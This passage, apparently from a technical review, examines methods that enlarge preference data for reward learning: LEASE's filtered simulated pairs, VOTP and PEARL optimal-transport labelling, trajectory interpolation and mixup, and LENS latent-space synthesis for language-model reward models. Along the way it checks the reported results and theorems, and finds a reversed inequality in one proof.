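| Walking and running | IQL | 65.2 | 66.0 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 67.7 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

In three of the four rows, LEASE comes close to the 2,000-label baseline or passes it. The largest gain is on walking and running with CQL. About two thirds of it comes from the half-expert walker log, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6, with a standard deviation of 18 across runs.

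With IQL, LEASE scored far below the baseline on two half-expert logs, with 55.9 against 94.3 on hopper and 60.2 against 91.0 on HalfCheetah. Without simulated pairs it scored 56.0 and 59.1, so the pairs made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow range of expert behaviour, which limits what the simulator can generate. But the walker log is also half-expert, and LEASE nearly matched the baseline there, scoring 108.1 against 109.4.

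The zero-reward test suggests another explanation. On the walker log, IQL scores 100.7 with no reward information, so even a poor reward model could appear to work. On the hopper log, LEASE scores 55.9, barely above the 53.6 that IQL gets from zero rewards, so LEASE's reward model may have contributed almost nothing to that score. The two papers used different code, so small differences between their scores mean little.

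Many of these logs also leave little room for improvement. When Liu and colleagues ran the baseline's own code with CQL on 100 labels instead of 2,000, its average fell by only 1.7 points on walking and running and 3.8 on the hand tasks. LEASE beat this 100-label version by 1.6 and 2.3 points. On three logs, raising the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 changed the score by at most one point. On walking and running, LEASE averaged 63.6 with 20 labels and 64.4 with 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this small difference to the simplicity of the benchmark's rewards.

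### What the filter contributes

Without the filter, simulated pairs often did harm. The table gives scores for four of the logs.

| Log | Policy learner | No simulated pairs | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | CQL | 77.4 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| Hopper, medium | CQL | 55.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| Hopper, half expert | CQL | 53.6 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half expert | CQL | 48.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
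| Walker, medium | IQL | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| Hopper, medium | IQL | 56.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Hopper, half expert | IQL | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
| HalfCheetah, half expert | IQL | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

Unfiltered simulated pairs lowered the score in five of the eight cases. They also narrowed the range of predicted rewards, so good and bad steps received similar rewards. Filtering improved on unfiltered training in every case. With IQL, though, it mostly undid the harm, leaving scores within about a point of those without simulated pairs.

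The filter raised pseudo-label accuracy only slightly on the three expert hand logs, from 85.4% to 87.4%. The paper's text reports gains of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9% for the three tasks, but its table shows 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points. The confidence test alone gave 86.0% and the spread test alone 85.1%. Since the spread test can reject few or no pairs at these thresholds, the 1.4-point gain from adding it to the confidence test may be variation between runs.

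If the 87.4% refers to accepted pairs, the reward models are badly calibrated. The threshold on these tasks is 0.95, so the models were at least 95% confident on average but wrong about one time in eight.

The thresholds also need careful tuning. Liu and colleagues tried four combinations with CQL on the medium walker log. The one they chose scored 78.4 and the other three scored between 70.3 and 72.4, compared with 77.4 without LEASE's simulated pairs. On the expert pen log, the best combination scored 130.6 and the others between 122.9 and 127.0, compared with 128.1 without simulated pairs. So on both logs, three of the four combinations did worse than using no simulated pairs. As with SURF's settings, tuning the thresholds this way requires a true reward.

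### Whether the filter notices a bad simulator

A simulated pair can be wrong because the reward models mislabel it or because the simulator predicts movement the robot could never make. The filter tests only the label, because all three reward models score the same simulated segments without information about whether those segments are possible.

Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a hopper keeps hopping smoothly after landing at an angle that would make it fall. The reward models have learned to favor smooth hopping, so they might give probabilities of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96 that this segment is better than a slower one. The mean is high and the spread is small, so the pair passes the filter. The label is correct for the simulated movement, but the reward model takes states and actions as input, so training on this pair can teach it to reward the action that causes the fall.

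Training the policy on real logged steps limits the damage, because simulator errors then affect it only through the reward model. The filter may also happen to reject pairs with very strange states, if the reward models disagree about them. But three networks trained on the same 100 comparisons can easily make the same mistake about unfamiliar states. Long simulated segments make the problem worse, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction.

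LEASE could test its generated segments more directly by adding a third threshold to its filter, to reject segments on which its five transition models disagree. The models will tend to disagree where the log holds little data. The paper's error bound has a term for wrong labels but none for wrong dynamics, and Liu and colleagues leave the quality of the generated segments to future work. They could measure it on these benchmarks by replaying the same actions in the original physics simulator.

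### Labelling by optimal transport

LEASE takes its labels from the same reward models it is meant to improve. Another approach finds labelled segments that resemble the unlabelled ones and transfers their labels. One way to match the segments is *optimal transport*, which finds the least-effort way to move a quantity from one set of places to another, such as sand from several heaps into several holes.

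Here the heaps are labelled segments and the holes are unlabelled ones. Each labelled segment i holds an equal share of a total mass of 1, and each unlabelled segment k must receive an equal share. The cost c of moving mass between two segments is the distance between them. A *transport plan* μ specifies how much goes where, and the best plan minimises

$$\sum_i\sum_k c(i,k)\,\mu_{ik}$$

Suppose a teacher has compared segments A and B and preferred A. Nobody has compared C and D. The distances are:

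| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

Each segment has a mass of 0.5. Matching A with C and B with D gives a total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Matching A with D and B with C gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The plan with the lower total matches C with A, the preferred segment, so C gets the better label.

The equal shares matter when both unlabelled segments look good. Suppose C and D are at distances of 1 and 2 from A, and 6 and 6.5 from B. Matching each to its nearest labelled segment would pair both with A and leave no way to choose between them. Under optimal transport, A has only enough mass for one of them. Pairing A with C and B with D gives an average distance of 3.75, compared with 4.0 for the opposite pairing, so C is again preferred. This helps to rank two decent attempts, but it can turn a near tie into a definite label.

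The method in the 2026 video paper, VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference), combines the evidence from all the labelled pairs into one score:

$$S(C,D)=\sum_i\sum_j R_{ij}\,(\mu_{iC}\,\mu_{jD}-\mu_{iD}\,\mu_{jC})$$

R is 1 if the teacher preferred i to j, −1 if the teacher preferred j, and 0 if the teacher called a tie or never compared them. (The paper uses the opposite signs.) VOTP divides the score by its largest possible value, so the result ranges from −1 to 1, and positive scores favour C. In the first example the score is 1.

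VOTP uses an approximate plan, which is faster to compute and spreads the mass more evenly. If A sent 0.4 to C and 0.1 to D, and B sent 0.1 to C and 0.4 to D, the score would be 0.6. VOTP keeps a pair only if the absolute value of its score reaches a threshold, which was 0.15 or 0.2 for walking tasks and between 0.35 and 0.45 for arm tasks.

In the main experiments, VOTP matched the 20 segments from ten labelled pairs with the two segments, C and D, of one unlabelled pair at a time. C and D must each receive half the mass, so an exact plan would assign ten labelled segments to each. A labelled pair counts for C if its preferred segment was assigned to C and the other to D, for D if the assignments were reversed, and for neither if both segments were assigned to the same one. A score of 0.4 means that four more of the ten labelled pairs count for C than for D.

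### VOTP's results with ten labels

VOTP uses video to measure the distance between segments. It renders each segment as a short clip and passes it through S3D, a model pretrained on videos of people's everyday activities, which turns the clip into a list of numbers. The reward model trains on the robot's states, not the video, using the ten labelled pairs and any unlabelled pairs that pass the threshold. There are 10,000 unlabelled pairs for each walking log and 50,000 for each arm log.

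The VOTP team used four walking logs and four arm logs, trained every policy in the table below with IQL, and ran each method five times. A scripted teacher labelled the pairs for every log except one hopper log, where the team used human labels because even large numbers of scripted labels had not produced a useful reward. The averages again come from the scores on individual logs.

| Reward used in training | Walking (score) | Arm tasks (success) |
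|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |
| Learned with scripted labels on all pairs | 92.4 | 73.1% |
| VOTP, 10 labels | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| LiRE, 10 labels | 84.9 | 64.0% |
| SURF, 10 labels | 60.7 | 49.0% |
| Learned from 10 labels only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| Zero at every step | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 9.6 | 34.2% |

On the arm tasks, a reward model trained on ten labels alone led to less success than zero reward and about as little as a reversed reward. SURF raised success to roughly the zero-reward level. VOTP raised it well above that level, close to the result of a reward model trained on correct labels for every pair. LiRE, which gets more information from its comparisons by arranging segments in a ranked list, came within four points of VOTP on these tasks without a video model or pseudo-labels.

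SURF's results also show that pseudo-labels can do harm when they come from a reward model trained on very few comparisons. On the hopper log with human labels, SURF's pseudo-labels lowered the score from 36.5 to 9.3, while VOTP's raised it to 91.1. VOTP's labels don't come from the reward model, so they can correct its errors.

Excluding ties, VOTP's pseudo-labels matched the scripted teacher's on 90% to 99% of pairs in six of the seven logs checked. The exception was a task of sweeping a puck into a hole, where 67% matched. Similar-looking clips may deserve different labels there, as in Kang and colleagues' driving example, since success can depend on whether the puck drops in. Despite these errors, training with VOTP's labels gave a 57.6% success rate on this task, close to the 59.0% from a reward model trained on correct labels and well above the 46.6% from zero rewards.

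Simpler ways to use similarity did worse: copying the label of the most similar labelled pair, comparing each segment with the average preferred and non-preferred segment, and weighting every label by similarity. Averaging did worse than copying, probably because it blurred the details that separate one attempt from another. Models pretrained on video generally did better than those pretrained on still images, which can't capture movement within a clip.

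Without pseudo-labels, matching the true reward's performance took about 50 to 100 labels on the walking tasks and about 1,000 on the arm tasks. On the door-opening task, VOTP with ten labels reached 84.0% success, compared with 79.2% for the true reward.

### Human labels and a real arm

The VOTP team also repeated seven of the tests with human labels. Four people without a robotics background labeled the arm tasks, and the labels for the walking tasks came from an earlier dataset. The average score across both kinds of task fell from 78.6 to 75.5. Most of the drop came from the half-expert walker log, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, below the 100.7 that IQL scored with zero rewards.

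On the half-expert hopper log, VOTP scored 109.3 with ten human labels, while LEASE scored 55.9 with 100 labels from crowdworkers. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the experiments other than the method, because the scores were already far apart without pseudo-labels. Ten scripted labels gave 89.1 in the VOTP experiments, and 100 crowdworker labels gave 56.0 in LEASE's. Nobody has run the two methods under the same conditions.

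In a test on a real robot arm, a person compared five pairs of clips for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP added pseudo-labels for 2,000 banana pairs and 3,000 drawer pairs. The robot trained with VOTP lifted the banana in eight of ten trials and opened the drawer in seven. With the same method but no pseudo-labels, it succeeded five times on each task, so the difference could be due to chance. But the reward model trained without pseudo-labels gave high rewards to a failed attempt at lifting the banana, while VOTP's didn't.

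VOTP's labels depend on what is visible in the video. Changing the lighting, textures or background of the unlabelled clips made little difference. On two arm tasks, average success stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% for unaltered clips. But video doesn't show how hard a gripper is squeezing, and the team warns that biases in the video model could carry over into the reward. The matching also slows down with more labels. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about nine seconds with ten labels and an hour with 500, though processing many pairs at once cut the hour to under seven minutes.

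### Labels from another task

A robot that has to learn many tasks would still need new comparisons for each one. Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, a different team from LEASE's, transfer labels from a task that people have already judged to one they haven't. The states of two tasks can mean different things, so the distance between a segment of one and a segment of the other may be meaningless. PEARL compares distances within each task instead, using the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*:

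$$\min_T\sum_{i,i',k,k'}\bigl|d_{\text{old}}(i,i')-d_{\text{new}}(k,k')\bigr|^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{i'k'}$$

Here i and i′ are segments of the old task, k and k′ are segments of the new one, and T is the transport plan. T is chosen to match two old segments that are far apart with two new segments that are as close to equally far apart as possible. The new pair's label is then a weighted sum of the old labels, with the closest matches weighted most heavily.

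For example, suppose segments A and B from one task are 3 units apart, and so are C and D from the other. Matching A with C and B with D fits perfectly, but so does matching A with D and B with C, and the two matchings give opposite labels. The right direction has to come from the pattern among many segments. If successful attempts look alike within each task while failures vary, the plan can match successes with successes. But if most failures in the new task look alike, perhaps because the arm never moves, the plan could match them with the old task's successes and reverse the labels.

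PEARL allows for errors in the transferred labels by training a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each reward. In tests on simulated robot-arm tasks, PEARL reports that labels transferred accurately and that its method clearly beat existing ones when human labels were scarce. VOTP argues that transfer between tasks brings high uncertainty, so it matches segments within one task.

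*PrefO2O*, published in October 2026, criticises PEARL for measuring distances on raw states and actions, which become unreliable when tasks differ. Its own method first learns a common representation from several labelled tasks. Each task has its own input layer, so the robots can have different numbers of joints. A second network represents the difference between the two segments of a pair, and the Gromov–Wasserstein matching uses those differences. The method gives labels less weight when a new pair looks unlike the old ones. Unlike PEARL, it lets the robot keep acting in the new task while it learns. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of methods trained on human labels for the new task. The method assumes that people want similar things across related tasks, such as efficient movement and a stable grip, so the labels could mislead a robot on a task where people want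 something else.

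## New pairs by interpolation and by noise in a latent space

VOTP and PEARL transfer labels to segments that a robot produced. Other methods also construct new segments. Interpolation averages a better example with a worse one, on the assumption that the result falls between them in quality. Adding noise changes one example slightly, on the assumption that its label stays the same. Both methods take very little compute, and both assumptions depend on how reward changes from one example to the next.

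### Averaging two ranked trajectories

Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, used interpolation to train simulated robots by imitation. Their system starts with a single expert trajectory (the sequence of states in a run) and no human comparisons. It assumes that the expert's behaviour is better than the learning policy's, trains a reward model on that ranking, improves the policy with the new reward, and repeats.

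Their loss differs from Bradley–Terry. The reward model learns to give every step of the worse trajectory a reward of 0 and every step of the better one a reward of k, a number the researchers choose. Interpolation then adds trajectories in between. For a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\tau_\lambda=\lambda\,\tau_{\text{better}}+(1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{worse}},\qquad \text{target reward}=\lambda k$$

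Each state in the new trajectory is a weighted average of the states at the same step in the two original trajectories. If k is 10, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 add three trajectories with targets of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. These extra targets make the reward rise gradually from the policy's behaviour to the expert's. Without them, the reward could stay flat near the policy's behaviour and jump near the expert's, so small improvements would not increase it.

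After two million steps, the two versions of the method reached 97% and 94% of the expert's performance on a humanoid walking task, compared with 78% for the best earlier method. They also came close to the expert on four simpler bodies. Sikchi and colleagues attribute most of the gain in learning speed to the new loss, the limited range of rewards and how often each model updates, so these scores don't show how much interpolation alone contributed. The method solved two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand, only after the researchers supplemented the interpolated rankings with ten trajectories ranked by the true reward.

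The finished rewards also weren't reusable, as in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment. This matters to anyone who wants a reward model rather than a trained policy.

### When averaging keeps the ranking

Suppose each step t of a segment has a list of features φₜ, such as speed and height, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φₜ. Average the features of segments A and B, which have the same length:

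$$R(\lambda)=\sum_t w\cdot\bigl(\lambda\varphi^A_t+(1-\lambda)\varphi^B_t\bigr)=R_B+\lambda\,(R_A-R_B)$$

If A is better than B, the mixture with more of A has the higher total, by (λ₁ − λ₂)(R_A − R_B). For example, if A's total is 2.0 higher than B's, a mixture with 75% of A has a total 1.0 higher than a mixture with 25%, and the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the better one falls from 0.88 for the original pair to 0.73 for the mixtures.

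If the reward model is linear too, the interpolated pair adds no new information, because its difference in features is just a smaller copy of the original difference. Interpolated pairs can add information only for a more flexible model, such as a neural network, and they train it to behave more like a linear one.

The guarantee also requires averaging the features themselves. Suppose a robot's reward equals its speed in either direction. Segment A moves right at 2 metres per second and earns 2 per step, and segment B moves left at 1 metre per second and earns 1 per step. Averaging the two speeds gives 1.5. But if the stored states contain velocity, which is +2 in A and −1 in B, the average is +0.5, so the mixture earns 0.5. This is less than either original earns, yet interpolation gives the mixture a target halfway between them. Sikchi and colleagues state the condition for the observations,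 the stricter version that their method needs.

Preferences between chatbot responses offer some support for linear rewards. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model picked the response people preferred 66% of the time on Anthropic's HH dataset, compared with 62% for a fully trained GPT-2 reward model. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is a weak baseline. The result shows that a linear model is a reasonable choice for that dataset, but not that people's preferences are linear, since the model got a third of the pairs wrong.

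### The link to mixup

Interpolating ranked trajectories is a version of *mixup*, a technique from image classification. Mixup takes two random training examples and averages both the inputs and the labels, as *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) sets out:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

An image made by blending 70% of a cat photograph with 30% of a lorry photograph gets the label "70% cat, 30% lorry". The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta distribution, whose single parameter controls how often the mixtures are close to even. That paper's version first filters out examples that are probably mislabelled, then mixes an easy example with an ambiguous one.

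Mixup usually makes one mixture from each pair of examples. *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes an ordered series of mixtures from each pair, much as Sikchi and colleagues do with trajectories. Shen, Yu and colleagues show that this can make the training steps less noisy, and report better accuracy and calibration than other versions of mixup on classification tasks.

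Mixing whole comparisons is harder to justify, because averaging labels isn't the same as averaging rewards. Suppose the first segment's reward is 4.0 higher than the second's in one pair, so its probability of being preferred is 0.98, and the rewards are equal in another pair, so the probability is 0.50. Mixing the two pairs equally and averaging the probabilities gives 0.74. But if reward is linear, the mixed pair has a reward gap of 2.0, and the correct probability is 0.88. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) instead combines the model's predicted distributions for the two original pairs, by averaging either the probabilities or their logarithms. For a Bradley–Terry model, averaging the logarithms gives 0.88. Sikchi and colleagues avoid the problem by interpolating the rewards directly.

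*MergeMix* (2025) also uses mixup, but to learn from preferences without a reward model. It applies a ranking loss directly to models that answer questions about images.

### Segments that could never happen

Averaging raw states can produce behaviour that no robot could perform. For example, if two recordings of the same walk are half a stride out of step, one has the left leg forward when the other has the right leg forward, so their average is a robot gliding with its legs together. Mixup is designed to produce unrealistic examples. *Continuous Transition* (2020), which applies mixup to robot control, explains that examples from outside the range of real data are meant to keep a network's predictions from becoming too irregular.

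Whether this does harm depends on what is trained on the segment. Unrealistic stretches are a problem if a policy learns to copy the segment. *MinInter* (2026) studied data generation that recombines recorded demonstrations for new starting positions and interpolates to complete the motion. More interpolation could make the trained robot perform worse, and choosing the demonstration that needed the least interpolation improved results.

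A reward model may tolerate less realistic segments. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), a language model invents a segment that heads more directly for the goal than the ones in the buffer, and the system labels it as preferred. These segments helped even when they were physically impossible. The explanation is that the reward model scores each step separately, so it doesn't matter whether one step could really follow another. This argument is good for impossible sequences of ordinary steps, but weaker for steps that are impossible in themselves, or when the reward depends on the action, as in the earlier example of the hopper that lands at a bad angle.

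*PRIMT* makes much smaller changes. A language model edits a trajectory that the teacher preferred, for example by adding a brief hesitation before the robot grasps a cube, and the edited version becomes the worse half of a new pair. Since the other steps stay the same, the reward model can learn exactly what made one segment worse. Interpolation doesn't isolate the difference in this way because it changes every step.

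### Latent spaces and variational autoencoders

One way to get more realistic mixtures is to average compressed descriptions of the segments instead of the segments. A *latent space* is the set of such descriptions, each a short list of numbers called a *code*. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns them with two neural networks. The encoder turns an example into a mean and a variance for each number in the code. The system draws a code at random from that distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the example from it. Training minimises

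$$L_{\text{VAE}}=\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\cdot\text{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr)$$

Here x is the example, z is its code and q is the distribution that the encoder produces. The KL divergence penalises codes that are far from a standard normal distribution, which packs them close together around zero. The random draws force the decoder to handle a small region around each code. Points near or between known codes are therefore more likely to decode into something sensible.

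*Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017) tried this with a simulated Jaco robot arm, after training a VAE on 1,500 reaching movements. Averaging the codes of two movements gave a movement that ended between the two original end points. Because the decoder was a policy that drove the simulated arm, the arm could perform the in-between movements. This solves the problem of the gliding robot, but the new movements still have to be ranked, because a realistic movement can be a bad one. In *Imitative Planning using Conditional Normalizing Flow* (2020), interpolating between two codes of a VAE trained on expert vehicle trajectories also gave smooth trajectories, but codes drawn at random often decoded into trajectories with a high planning cost.

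Interpolating codes assumes that quality changes steadily along the line between two examples, which may be far apart. Suppose one car passes a pillar on the left, another passes it on the right, and a person prefers the left. A good decoder could turn the code halfway between them into another pass on the left that is better than both, but the label for that pass would still place it in the middle.

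Adding noise to one code requires much weaker assumptions than interpolating between two. The new example inherits the original's label, as a cropped segment does in SURF, so the label only has to stay correct in a small region around each code. It can still be wrong there, because two answers to a medical question that recommend 5 and 50 milligrams of a drug may have almost identical codes.

Tien and colleagues added noise to a robot's actions to produce runs they could rank by noise level. They cite earlier work by Brown and colleagues showing that expected performance falls steadily as this noise increases. Noise in a latent space is instead added in the hope that the ranking won't change.

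### How LENS makes a pair

LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis) applies latent noise to language models. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, make the new pairs from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads, and train the reward model on those. The method has five steps:

1. Feed each prompt and response to a frozen language model and save the last layer's final output, which for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 4,096 numbers.
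2. Train a small VAE to compress these embeddings to 16 numbers and rebuild them.
3. Add normally distributed noise to each code several times, and keep the noisy codes that the VAE considers most likely.
4. Decode them into new embeddings, and pair preferred ones with rejected ones.
5. Train a two-layer network, the *reward head*, on the real and new pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The VAE has an extra term in its loss that pushes the codes of the preferred and rejected responses apart:

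$$L=L_{\text{VAE}}(e^+)+L_{\text{VAE}}(e^-)-\gamma\,W_2(q^+,q^-)$$

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response, W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of their codes, and the weight γ is 0.1. The KL term keeps this distance from growing without limit by pulling both distributions towards zero.

The encoder's last layer has two versions, one for preferred responses and one for rejected ones, so the code depends on the label as well as the response. The VAE could therefore widen the gap between preferred and rejected codes by adding a fixed offset to every preferred code, whatever the response contains. The decoder might carry some of that offset into the new embeddings, and the reward head could learn to recognise it, even though real responses at test time don't have it. Tao and colleagues don't examine this, though one test would be to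 train a reward head to tell new preferred embeddings from new rejected ones and evaluate it only on real pairs.

As written, the pairing rule combines every preferred embedding with every rejected one, even when the responses are to different prompts. With 1,000 original pairs, that gives a million combinations before any noise is added. The experiments use between two and eight times the original data, so they can have used only a small fraction of these combinations, and the rule doesn't include a way to choose them.

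Nobody has compared answers across prompts. Suppose the true rewards are 5.0 and 4.0 for the two answers to one prompt, and 2.0 and 1.0 for the answers to another. The rule would train the model to rank the 2.0 answer above the 4.0 one. Comparisons within a prompt can still be correct. If the model subtracts 4.5 from both answers to the first prompt and 1.5 from both answers to the second, each preferred answer scores 0.5 and each rejected one −0.5, which satisfies every label. But the small reward head then has to learn how much to subtract for each prompt, and its scores can no longer show that one prompt got better answers than another.

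### The first theorem

Tao and colleagues prove two theorems about LENS. The first limits how much the noise can reduce the gap between a preferred and a rejected response. With r* for the best reward head that the network's design allows, and a hat for a synthetic embedding, it states that with high probability

$$r^*(\hat e^+)-r^*(\hat e^-)\;\ge\;r^*(e^+)-r^*(e^-)-2L_r\,(L_g\,t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}$$

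The proof considers each embedding separately. Noise moves the embedding's code by at most t, and the decoder stretches that distance by a factor of at most L_g. Reconstruction error, which is present even without noise, adds at most ε, so the decoded embedding is within L_g t + ε of the original. L_r and α limit how much the reward can change over that distance. If α is 1, the change is at most L_r times the distance. The bound has a factor of 2 because both responses in the pair move.

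With 16 latent dimensions and 95% probability, the theorem's t is about 6.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. The paper gives 0.01 as the variance in one place and as the standard deviation in another, so t is either 0.64 or 0.064. The measured reconstruction error averaged about 0.83, but the theorem needs a limit that holds for every embedding. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 2.86. With α = 1, t = 0.64 and a decoder that doesn't stretch distances, the theorem guarantees the ranking of an average pair only if L_r is below 0.97. Tao and colleagues don't report L_r or L_g, so the formula alone can't show that their synthetic pairs are correctly ranked.

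Their direct check is more convincing. They trained a reward model on 100,000 real pairs and used it to score the originals and their synthetic versions. The synthetic pairs kept 93.9% of the original rankings, and the average score gap shrank only from 2.86 to 2.64. About 6% of the rankings were reversed, on top of any errors in the human labels.

The theorem and the check both concern a synthetic pair made from one original pair. If the preferred embedding comes from one prompt and the rejected one from another, the algebra still holds, but the starting gap r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) may be negative. The theorem would then show only that noise can't do much to correct a wrong label.

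### The second theorem and its exponent

The second theorem is about whether the extra pairs improve the reward model. Take N original pairs and expand them to kN. The reward model's error, meaning its loss on unseen pairs above that of the best possible head, is at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{D}{kN}}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,B_0\,N^{-p}$$

D is a measure of complexity, set to about 4,099 and based on the size of the embedding. The first term falls as k grows, since there are more pairs. The second is the bias from training on imperfect copies. The exponent p describes how fast the VAE's reconstruction error falls with more original data. Dividing by the same limit without synthetic pairs, and letting k grow very large, leaves

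$$\rho\,N^{1/2-p},\qquad \rho=\frac{B_0}{C_1\sqrt{D}}$$

Synthetic pairs lower the limit if this ratio is below 1. If p is above one half, the ratio falls as N grows, so more original data helps. If p is below one half, the ratio rises with N, so synthetic pairs help only when there are few originals.

Tao and colleagues measured p at about 0.26. They estimated C₁ at 0.24 and B₀ at 5.63, which makes ρ about 0.37 and gives a critical value of 66 pairs. They conclude that LENS is guaranteed to help with at least 66 original pairs, but their proof reverses an inequality at this step. Because the exponent in N^(1/2−p) < 1/ρ is positive, N must be *below* the critical value. The table applies the formula with their constants. Numbers above 1 mean that synthetic pairs make the limit worse.

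| Original pairs | Ratio at 8 times the data | Ratio with unlimited synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| 50,000 | 4.66 | 4.92 |

Even with 50 originals, the limit improves only if LENS expands the data more than 200 times. With the 1,000 originals used in the main experiments, the limit gets worse by a factor of about two.

A faster fall in the reconstruction error wouldn't fully repair the theorem. The distance between an original and its noisy copy also includes the noise, which stays the same size however much data the VAE gets, but the proof treats the whole distance as if it shrank with N. The proof also compares only upper bounds on the two errors, and the error with the smaller upper bound isn't necessarily the smaller error.

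Tao and colleagues estimated B₀ from the measured losses of reward models trained on doubled data. With their constants, the formulas for 1,000 pairs give an excess loss of about 0.49 without synthetic pairs and 0.81 with them. A model that gave every pair a 50% probability would have an excess loss of at most 0.69, so either LENS made the reward model badly overconfident or the fitted curves are poor. In the main experiments, however, doubling the data clearly improved the responses that the model chose. Both results could be right, because overconfidence raises the loss without changing the ranking.

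### Results with 1,000 original pairs

The main tests used 1,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, which covers helpful and harmless conversation, and 1,000 from TL;DR, which covers summaries of Reddit posts. For each test prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses and the reward model under test picked one. A Skywork reward model, used as the gold reward model, then scored that response, so the results measure agreement with the Skywork model rather than with people.

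For comparison, Llama also generated new responses to the training prompts. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair. This reward model was trained on the full datasets, each with more than 100,000 samples, so the text-based pairs drew on far more human labels than LENS had. The table gives average gold scores. The first two rows use the new text, and the others use only new embeddings.

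| Method | HH-RLHF, original data | 2× | 4× | 8× | TL;DR, original data | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, reward head only | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
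| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS had the highest score on both datasets at every size, and also beat three methods in which the language model labels its own responses. With eight times the data, its scores varied by 0.12 and 0.07 over three runs, less than its lead over the best text-based method. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than the table, 2.17 and 1.46. The table doesn't give the variation for the other methods.

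LENS also outperformed text-based pairs with five other language models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, by 0.09 to 0.31 at four times the data. In a further test, each reward model chose responses for fine-tuning a copy of Llama. GPT-4 preferred the copy trained on the LENS reward model's choices 61% of the time.

Synthetic pairs were still a poor substitute for real ones. Expanding 100 original pairs to 400 raised the gold score from 0.68 to 0.93, well short of the 1.43 from 1,000 real pairs. LENS still helped when it started from more data, up to 50,000 pairs. The second theorem, once corrected, gives no reason to expect this.

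### Where the gain could come from

Surprisingly, LENS learned about people's preferences only from the 1,000 original labels, yet it did better than training on thousands of new text pairs labelled by a model trained on 100 times as many labels. This may be partly because the text-based method paired the best response with the worst. Such pairs are easy to judge, while choosing the best of 16 responses takes finer distinctions. Tao and colleagues tuned the randomness of the generated text, which moved the text-based method's score only between 1.63 and 1.78 at four times the data, but they don't report a version with pairs closer in quality.

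The noise experiments suggest that exploring new regions of the latent space explains only part of LENS's advantage. They all used 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF expanded four times, a setup in which the default settings scored 1.96.

| Variance of the noise | Gold score |
|---|---|
| No synthetic pairs | 1.43 |
| 0.001 | 1.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 |

With the smallest noise, the new embeddings are close to what the VAE would produce without noise, but they still give more than a third of the gain. Compressing 4,096 numbers to 16 discards most of the detail in a response, so a reward head trained on the simplified copies may rely less on chance patterns in the 1,000 examples. If so, training the reward head directly on the 16-number codes or penalising large weights more heavily might give much of the benefit more simply. The comparisons include neither method. Adding noise to the raw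 embeddings isn't an adequate substitute, because it leaves the chance patterns in place.

Raising the separation term's weight from 0 to 0.1 improved the result, but 0.5 and 1.0 made it worse. Tao and colleagues suspect that strong separation makes the synthetic pairs too easy to tell apart, so the reward head learns little from them. Sharing the encoder's last layer between preferred and rejected responses cut the gold score from 1.96 to 1.47, nearly the level without synthetic pairs. Training separate VAEs for the two groups lowered it further, to 1.35. So the method works only if the VAE has information about which response people preferred, which makes it more important to find out whether the new embeddings carry an artificial mark.

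The weight on the KL term also affects the score. Weights from 0.5 to 2 gave scores between 1.88 and 1.96, but 0.1 gave 1.48 and 5 gave 1.23, below the score with no synthetic pairs. As with SURF and LEASE, tuning these settings requires an outside measure of quality, here the gold reward model.

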